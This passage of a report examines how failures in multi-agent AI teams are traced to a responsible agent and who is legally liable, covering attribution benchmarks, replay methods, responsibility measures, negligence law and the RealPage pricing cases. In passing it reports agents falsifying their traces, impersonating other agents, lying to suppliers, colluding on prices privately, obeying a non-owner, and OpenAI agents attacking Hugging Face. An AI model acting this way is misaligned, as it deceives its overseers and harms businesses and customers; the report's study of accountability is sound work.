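Researchers who study failure attribution usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They imagine correcting each mistake in turn and letting the agents continue. If the buyer had read £48, the team would have paid the right amount. If the checker had rejected the order, the company would also have kept its money. The buyer's mistake came first, so it is the decisive error and the buyer is the responsible agent. The payment agent made no mistake, because its job is to pay what the checker approves.

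*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, under which a mistake is not decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. Under this rule, the failure became inevitable only when the checker approved the order, so the checker is responsible. Both rules are reasonable, since a company may want to repair the buyer to reduce misread prices or repair the checker so that its safeguard works. But accuracy figures from tests that use different rules are not directly comparable.

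Neither rule considers intent. The answer would be the same if the buyer had written £84 to benefit the supplier.

### The first results

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this problem, a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs, some by teams that people had designed and others by teams that software had assembled. Experts read the records and labelled one responsible agent and one decisive step in each. The researchers then had language models look for the same agent and step in three ways:

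- all at once, where the model reads the whole record and answers
- step by step, where it reads in order and stops at the first step it judges decisive
- binary search, where it decides which half of the record contains the error, then halves that part again until one step remains

The best results were about 54% for the agent and 14% for the step.

Step accuracy is low partly because the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination". A payment of £8,400 for £4,800 worth of chairs looks more alarming than the two swapped digits that caused it, so a model that judges each step separately may pick the payment as the mistake.

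The records also left out some of what the agents had read, though they included what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from these records. If a record shows that the buyer wrote "£84" but doesn't include the supplier's quote, a developer can't tell whether the buyer misread the price or the supplier asked for £84.

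### Accuracy since then

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, automatically produced more than 2,000 labelled failures and used them to train a small model. They report that it outperformed much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the trained model is not publicly available, which makes this result hard for outsiders to check.

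Later methods also use general-purpose models but make them trace how information moved between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, and follow each suspicion back to its source and forward to its effects. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also checks whether each agent faithfully used what it received. In one of its examples, a program correctly returned the towns Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent reported Honolulu and Quincy. A map showing only that the agent relied on the program would look the same if the program had made the error.

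The table compares results on Who&When with those on two newer collections of failures.

| Failed runs | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, first tests in 2025 | Best original result | 54% | 14% |
| Who&When, all runs | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, teams designed by people | BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, teams assembled by software | BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% |
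| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Model that searches full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, one team design | BLADE | 84.0% | 80.9% |

TraceElephant is Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, and its traces include what each agent had read. The judging model was also given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, which a company often won't have, accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent at fault and 26.1% for identifying the step.

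The figures of 80% or more come from artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* (2026) describes 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. Inserted errors seem much easier to find. In tests by Deng and colleagues, a model that read the whole record found the exact step in 68% to 72% of these runs, but in only 15% to 18% of the original Who&When runs. The data can also reveal the answer. Guo and colleagues found that a log kept by the lead agent identified the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed the log before testing.

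On natural failures, the best methods therefore find the exact step about half the time. Exactness may matter less than these scores suggest, since a developer who reads the surrounding steps anyway would lose little from a near miss. When Deng and colleagues accepted an answer one step away from the label, the simple method's accuracy on Who&When rose to about 46%, compared with 55% to 57% for DeFA. With a margin of three steps, it did better than DeFA on one of the three models tested.

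The labels are also open to dispute. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts examined 289 runs and, in up to about 60% of cases, disagreed on which step had failed. One expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another would accept writing a program first, so they object to different steps. The paper argues that models score low largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. It ranks steps by how many experts blamed them, which gives developers a sensible order in which to investigate.

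Sometimes no agent is at fault because the task itself is defective, as with the impossible tasks that OpenAI's agents received. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether models could tell defective tasks from agents' mistakes in software engineering. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best judge, which could run the code, scored 0.83 with people, close to the 0.93 that people scored with one another. Weaker models tended to attribute agents' mistakes to the task.

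### Replaying a run with one step changed

Someone who reads a trace can only guess what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The company can test that guess with a replay, in which it restores the team to its state just before the suspected step, changes that step, and lets the agents continue.

Zhang and colleagues used replay to label failures for AgenTracer. A model given the correct answer proposed a small correction to the first step, and the agents ran again from there. If they still failed, the model corrected the second step instead, and so on until a run succeeded. The model was instructed not to reveal the full solution, because a correction that contained the answer could make a harmless early step look decisive.

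This search takes a lot of computation. If a run has 50 steps and the decisive error is at step 30, the search takes 30 replays totalling 1,065 steps, about 21 times as many as the original run. Reading the trace first and replaying only the likely candidates takes less computation. Chen and colleagues did this and raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for the extra work. Reading alone costs very little. Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing all 1,228 of their failed runs with BLADE cost about $1.90.

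A replay also needs a safe copy of everything the agents can change, so that repeating a payment does not send the company's supplier real money again. Outside services are harder to copy. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a case in which the agents' request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but returned an error during the replay, so the replay could not test the same failure.

Even with perfect copies, language models can make different choices on each run. Suppose the company corrects the buyer's price and replays the order once, and the team pays the right amount. The checker might have caught the error on that run even without the correction, so one success is weak evidence. The company has to replay the order many times both with and without the correction. If 19 of 20 corrected runs succeed and only 12 of 20 unchanged runs do, the correction probably helps.

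*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the agent make its decision again without any correction. Suppose the buyer misreads 20% of prices, the checker misses 30% of the buyer's mistakes, and the payment agent always pays approved orders. After an order fails, the company restarts the run from different points.

| Restart from | Chance that the team overpays again |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant step before the buyer reads the price | 6% |
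| The buyer's reading of the price | 6% |
| The checker's approval | 30% |
| The payment | 100% |

The irrelevant step appears to matter as much as the misreading, because restarting from either gives both the buyer and the checker another chance. To avoid this error, Shah chooses the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. Here that is the checker's approval, so this method also gives a different answer from the standard definition.

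A replay can differ from the original run for reasons unrelated to the agents. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states of a test system that used a fixed program instead of a language model and had tools that failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position too made all 24 match the original run.

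A company should therefore replay the run unchanged and compare it with the original before testing any correction. It should compare the agents' actions as well as the result, because the final scores in this experiment were identical even when the runs had diverged. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported check of this kind for any existing attribution method. If the model runs on a provider's servers, an exact match may be impossible, and the company has to rely on many repetitions.

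### When several agents are responsible

Looking for one decisive error fails when several mistakes would each have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose a supplier sends a false invoice, either of two checkers can release the payment, and both approve it. Correcting one approval would not stop the payment, because the other would still release it, so by the standard definition neither checker made a decisive error. If the payment instead needs both approvals, correcting either one would stop it. Under the same definition, the decisive error is then the approval that came first, although the second checker made the same mistake.

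In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other agents' actions that would have to change before this agent's action alone decided the outcome. Suppose eleven agents vote 11–0 to approve an invoice. Five votes would have to change to make the result 6–5, at which point each remaining vote for approval is decisive, so every voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. If the vote was already 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six agents that approved the invoice has a degree of responsibility of 1.

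The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides a total among the agents. To calculate it, one adds the agents' mistakes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each mistake adds to the total. In the chair order, suppose the buyer's mistake would have caused a delay costing £200 if the checker had caught it, and the checker's carelessness would have done no harm if the price had been right. Together the two mistakes cost £3,600.

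- If the buyer's mistake comes first, it adds £200 and the checker's adds £3,400.
- If the checker's mistake comes first, it adds nothing and the buyer's adds £3,600.

The buyer's average is (£200 + £3,600)/2 = £1,900, and the checker's is (£3,400 + £0)/2 = £1,700. These shares add up to the whole £3,600 loss.

| Case | Chockler–Halpern, each agent | Shapley, each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 1/11 |
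| 6–5 vote, majority voters | 1 | 1/6 |
| Two checkers approve, either is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two checkers approve, both are needed | 1 | 1/2 |

Shapley shares are convenient for dividing a cost, but the two checkers get the same shares in both cases, so the shares do not show whether one correct decision would have prevented the payment. The Chockler–Halpern measure does show this, but its values need not add up to 1, so it cannot be used to divide the cost.

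Neither calculation accounts for an agent's duties or what it could have known. A checker deceived by a perfect forgery gets the same share as one that never opened the invoice. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame that depends on what the agent believed. Both calculations also assume that each agent could be changed independently. If the eleven voters are copies of one model that misreads "1.250", each copy gets only 1/6, but replacing the model could change every vote. If the model were counted as a single cause, it would get 1.

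Measuring the Shapley value by replay also takes a lot of computation. Ten agents have 1,024 possible combinations of mistakes, and the company would have to replay each one many times. Shah instead estimates the value from a sample of orderings. In a simulated failure that occurred only when two steps both went wrong, the estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 for each. Shah tested the method only on simulations with known causes.

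A company that wants to repair its team may only need to know which agent to fix first, not how to divide the blame. Yu and colleagues, whose REPA method predicts how errors spread, compare each agent's work with a reference run and subtract the decline that its inputs explain. Suppose the buyer's score falls by 0.50 and the checker's by 0.45. If the checker normally inherits 80% of the buyer's decline, 0.40 of its fall comes from the buyer and only 0.05 is its own, so the company should start with the buyer.

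### The records that attribution needs

When Chen and colleagues removed what the agents had read from the traces, step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. When they also removed the description of the team and its set-up, it fell to 17%. To investigate the chair order, the company would need four kinds of record:

- **A stable identity for every running copy.** "The checker" is not enough if ten copies of the checker were working that day.
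- **A log that the agents cannot alter.** Agents can falsify their own traces, as Wijk and colleagues found, so the company should store its log out of their reach.
- **The origin of every message.** The software that carries a message should record its sender, because agents can post under other names or disguise their code as another agent's work. It should also record which documents and earlier messages the sender had read.
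- **The versions of models, prompts and tools.** If the provider has updated the checker's model since the failure, a replay tests a different checker.

*MAS-Lab* (2026) describes a system that combines several of these. A versioned specification defines each agent's identity, abilities and limits, and a shared identifier links related events into one trace. The system also records when a rule blocks an action. If the checker never opened the quote, an investigator could see whether it hadn't tried or had lacked permission.

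Companies sometimes keep only the finished document. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes embedding a trace of each agent's identity in the text as the agent writes, so that investigators can later tell which agent wrote each part. This could identify the agent that wrote "£84", but the company would still need the quote to know whether that agent had misread it.

### Agent identifiers and privacy

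Internal records do not help much when the agent at fault belongs to someone else. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that outsiders could use to check whether they are dealing with an AI agent and which one. A selling agent's invoices could each carry an identifier that can be traced to the company running the agent. The buyer could then report that company for a false invoice even if it had changed its trading name. Whether the selling company has to pay is a legal question.

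An identifier is useful only if other agents cannot copy it. A cryptographic signature can prevent copying if the recipient checks it. A valid signature shows only that a message came from the holder of a particular key, not who told the agent to send it.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. If the buyer uses the same identifier with every supplier, the suppliers can pool their records and work out what the company buys, what it pays and perhaps what it is planning. For a personal shopping agent, a permanent identifier could link someone's medicines to their travel and job search. Full traces reveal even more, since they may contain private emails and contracts.

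The buyer could instead use a different identifier with each supplier, while a registry keeps the list that connects them and opens it only to investigate a complaint. Suppliers could no longer track the buyer by its identifier, but the registry still could, and anyone who broke into it would get the whole list. Deleting old entries would limit the damage from a break-in but make frauds discovered later harder to trace.

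## Who is legally responsible

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and it has no property with which to pay damages. If the purchasing team's buyer agent invents a delivery, tracing the mistake to that agent does not get the company its money back. The possible defendants are the people and companies that built, adapted or used the agent. Lawyers disagree about which of them should be held responsible for an act that none of them intended.

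### Why the agent is not a defendant

Legal persons do not have to be human. A company can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, and a legislature could give AI agents the same status. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan which argues that legal personhood for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient. Legal systems have recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers, but these have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes acts with no identifiable human in that role.

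Personhood could also make it harder for victims to recover their losses. If the checker were a legal person with £500 in its account, a supplier that won a £40,000 claim against it would get only £500, and the company that profited from the checker would keep its money. A legislature could require the checker to carry insurance, but it could just as easily require the company to carry it.

Courts can give legal effect to an AI agent's conduct without treating the agent as a legal person. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

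### Why fraud is hard to prove

Fraud requires a guilty state of mind as well as a false statement. Suppose a company's AI buying agent falsely tells a chair supplier that a competitor has quoted £40 a chair, and the supplier lowers its price. The company's managers may know nothing about this. The agent may have had all the genuine quotes available, but the law has not settled whether that counts as knowledge. The supplier has lost money because of the false claim, but perhaps no person has committed fraud.

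This difficulty doesn't arise if a manager told the buyer to invent quotes, because the manager is using the agent to deceive, as they might use a letter. A manager who discovers the invented quotes and lets them continue also knows about the deception. One who ignores repeated warnings may be reckless, which is enough for fraud in some places.

Responsibility for incentivised misconduct is harder to judge. The owners in Vending-Bench Arena told their agents to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and some agents lied to suppliers. A real owner who gave that instruction could argue that they never mentioned lying. Whether a court accepted this might depend on what the owner knew about earlier agents' behaviour.

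### Treating the agent's acts as its user's

An employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it knew nothing about them. Ayres and Balkin (2024) would apply a similar principle to AI. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program. By that reasoning, a company that would be liable if a human buyer invented a quote should also be liable if an AI buyer does.

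Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they had agreed. This could matter in an example from Reid and colleagues, in which a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. If the seller had no reason to know of the change, the company would probably have to honour the deal.

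The comparison with employment is weaker for fraud. An employer is liable for a wrong its employee commits, and a human buyer who knowingly invents a quote commits fraud. If a court finds that an AI buyer cannot know or intend anything, then the AI buyer has not committed fraud, and there is no fraud for the company to be liable for.

### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to fill this gap. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. An invented low quote foreseeably leads the supplier to cut its price, so a court would treat the buyer as having intended the cut. The other is to ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably, even where a human defendant would be liable only if they acted knowingly or recklessly.

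A presumption of intent and a test of reasonable care can lead to different results. If the company had tested the AI buyer carefully and blocked every kind of invented quote it found, a new kind of invented quote might still count as intended under the presumption, even though the company had acted reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin justify their position by arguing that tests of a person's actual state of mind protect human freedom, and a program has no such freedom to protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who sent threatening messages understood their threatening character, partly because people unsure which statements are illegal might otherwise say nothing. But Ayres and Balkin also say that the real parties are always the humans behind the technology, and those humans can be deterred. A firm that must pay for its agent's false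 statements might stop using the agent for useful ones too. They consider a negligence standard flexible enough to avoid this.

A rival proposal, Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026), keeps the distinction between lies and mistakes. It would use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Gervais and Nay draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. They separate an AI's legal status from who is responsible for its conduct. The law firm Jones Walker says the responsible parties could include developers, deployers, integrators and users.

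This approach might distinguish between the selling agent that planned to resend a paid invoice under a new number and the buying agent that wrote "delivery confirmed" when its database failed. But a court would need good evidence of how each agent reached its decision. Agents can falsify their traces, and their written reasoning may not be what produced the action. Objective standards need less of this evidence, but they would treat planned and careless deception more alike.

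Both are academic proposals that courts are free to ignore.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

Negligence law already uses an objective test, which is whether the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If one in every 1,000 orders worth £40,000 each has a false delivery record, the expected loss is £40 an order, so a £5 check of the courier's own record would be a reasonable precaution.

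A developer may reply that nobody could have foreseen the odd series of steps that led to the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a paper on personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that accepting this excuse would put responsibility in the wrong place. Much depends on how specifically a court describes what the developer had to foresee. Nobody could have predicted that the buyer would write "delivery confirmed" about these chairs on that day, but developers know that language models sometimes invent answers to fill gaps.

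California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added this section. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

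Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove its case, and the defendant can present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. The checker's supplier could therefore argue that the company running the buyer was careless, but it could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the checker approved the invoice on its own.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey human laws from the start. Agents would have to obey the law as well as know it, which Claude Opus 5 did not reliably do in the vending-machine market.

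### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, so the victim may not have to prove that its maker was careless. In the United States, it differs less from negligence when the defect is in the design, because courts often weigh a product's risks against its usefulness. Ayres and Balkin compare a model that produces defamatory falsehoods to a badly designed product. Different companies may train the model, adapt it and offer it to customers, and Ayres and Balkin would give each a duty that matches its role and would not let a warning excuse a careless design.

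The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them.

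The directive would not help the purchasing company, however, because only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss is not enough, so even a consumer whose shopping agent paid a false invoice would have to rely on other law.

The EU's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, might have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

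### Three suppliers and many hands

Suppose the purchasing company gets its buying agent from supplier A, its checking agent from supplier B and its payment agent from supplier C. The buying agent falsely confirms a delivery, the checking agent approves the invoice, and the payment agent sends £40,000 for chairs that never arrive. The company's obvious claim is against the chair seller. If the seller has disappeared, the company has to try to recover the money from the agents' suppliers.

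Each supplier has a plausible defense. A can say that B's checker was there to catch mistakes by A's buying agent. B can say that its checker compared the documents it received and that they matched. C can say that its agent paid approved invoices, as it was supposed to. All three can also point out that the company chose to connect their agents.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. One common answer is to blame the person at the top, who may have had little control over the result. Another is to blame the whole institution, but this can let individuals escape responsibility. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

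Applying the negligence calculation to each supplier separately can leave a gap. If the expected loss is £40 an order, a £5 check that stops 90% of false deliveries saves £36. Once one supplier makes that check, the remaining expected loss is £4, and a second check of the same kind would save at most £3.60, less than it costs. Each supplier can therefore argue that one of the others should have made the one worthwhile check. If none of them did, the company loses its money.

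The contracts can prevent this by specifying who must check deliveries. They may also limit how much the company can recover, since software suppliers often cap their liability. Courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, particularly between businesses that could have dealt with the risk by contract.

An outside victim, such as the chair supplier that cut its price because of the invented quote, has a single defendant if the law treats the agents' acts as the company's own. Otherwise, the victim would have to find out how three agents it never chose had worked together. After compensating the victim, the company can try to recover the money from A, B or C.

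Sometimes the person who gives an agent a harmful instruction is neither its owner nor its supplier. The agent Ash, for example, reset its email account at the request of someone who did not own it. Shapira and colleagues distinguish between the agent's owner, who had exposed Ash to other people's requests with few restrictions; the provider, which had trained its model; and people without authority over the agent, such as the non-owner who approved the reset. They describe responsibility for such harms as unresolved.

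### Responsibility across company boundaries

Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report for the Australian government explains how hard it can be to trace an act to a responsible company. It sorts agent systems by how much governance they share. If the purchasing company runs all three agents on its own systems, it can set the rules and keep the records for the whole team. If suppliers A, B and C each run their own agent under a shared agreement, each sees only its part. On the open internet, the agents may have no common rules.

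Better records would help trace many harms, but some harms have no decisive step because they result from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues conclude that one can attribute such harms only to the participating agents together.

Even after investigators find the agent, they may not be able to tell whom it was working for. Several people may share the account it uses, or the company may not record whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent to a named owner and deciding in advance who is accountable for what, so that responsibility does not depend on finding a single step at fault afterwards.

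When agents belong to different companies, the companies need a way to join their records. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and a log in which each company signs the part describing its own agents' actions. Signing commits a company to its account, which would make it harder for the company to change its story later, though it does not prove that the actions happened. They also suggest that companies agree on how to resolve disputes and allow a cancellation period for large transactions.

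These are suggested controls, and the report does not recommend legislation. A company that followed them would have better evidence, but a court would still have to decide who should pay.

### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law covers price-fixing better than tacit collusion. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a claimant has to show some kind of agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as not in itself unlawful. EU law also covers looser "concerted practices", but it allows firms to adapt independently to their competitors' behavior.

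One reason for this rule is that a ban would be hard to obey. A petrol station owner can see a neighbour's price from the road, and a court could hardly order the owner to ignore it. Critics can reply that customers pay too much whether or not the sellers made an agreement.

The GPT-4 sellers studied by Fish and colleagues exchanged no messages, so their high prices alone would probably not prove an agreement. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on minimum prices over a private channel. Human managers who did the same would be fixing prices illegally. A court would have to decide whether the agents' messages counted as their owners' agreement even if the owners didn't know about them. If the messages did count, a company would face more legal risk from agents that discuss their prices than from agents that reach the same prices without communicating.

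A marketplace can go further than the law. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, an online marketplace bans price collusion in its terms, monitors prices across all sellers and suspends agents whose prices rise together. Sellers have little reason to accept such rules voluntarily, because they benefit from collusion at their customers' expense. Suspending agents for parallel price rises would also penalize innocent sellers whenever a cost they share went up.

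### The RealPage cases

The best-known litigation over pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to landlords. The software combined private information from competing landlords, such as new leases and renewal offers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The government alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed with RealPage to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their rents.

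In the RealPage case, the government alleged agreements between companies, so the court did not have to decide whether independent programs may collude tacitly. The government also alleged that both RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices. Owners of language-model agents that act as sellers might not have such knowledge.

Under the settlement, RealPage may not use competing landlords' private data to calculate rents, with limited exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It must also let landlords reject its recommendations, and an outside monitor will check its compliance for three years. RealPage paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal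 In Antitrust Suit*).

Renters brought a separate class action. On 15 October 2026, a judge gave final approval to 37 settlements in which 41 defendants will pay about $360 million, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Robins Kaplan, one of the renters' law firms. RealPage was not among those defendants, and Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the case against the company continues. The settling landlords deny wrongdoing. Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026) told renters in a July notice that the court had not decided who was right.

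State cases also continue. In July 2026, a judge ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders but not damages on behalf of residents, because the private settlements had barred those claims (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). In May, North Carolina's attorney general's office told WSOC-TV that its case was still active.

The settlements show what companies will pay or change to end a lawsuit, but they do not establish that the software was illegal. A firm whose agents read only public prices could not tell from the settlements whether it is breaking the law.

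### California's AB 325

California amended its competition law with AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to recommend, set or otherwise influence prices or other commercial terms. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt the recommended price or term.

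The definition is not limited to private data, so it might cover two sellers that use the same language model to respond to each other's public prices. But using a common pricing algorithm is not illegal by itself. A claimant must also show a conspiracy or coercion, and sellers like those in Fish and colleagues' experiment may have engaged in neither.

AB 325 makes it easier to start a case. The complaint must make the alleged conspiracy plausible, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could give the claimant access to the sellers' traces, which might contain a proposal to fix prices. The claimant would still have to prove the conspiracy to win.

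### The 2026 incidents

Prosecutors would face the same difficulty with the attack on Hugging Face as with fraud, because computer-crime laws usually require intent and no person told OpenAI's agents to attack anyone. A civil claim for negligence would be more straightforward. In a California court, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense, but OpenAI could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Hugging Face could answer that OpenAI's staff had found agents using an improvised message board in June and let the run continue.

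The detailed public accounts of the attack come from OpenAI and the outside investigators it invited, and neither establishes who is liable. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the adequacy of its safeguards from their investigation, though this would be a central question in a negligence case. A court or official inquiry would need evidence on that question as well as the agents' traces.
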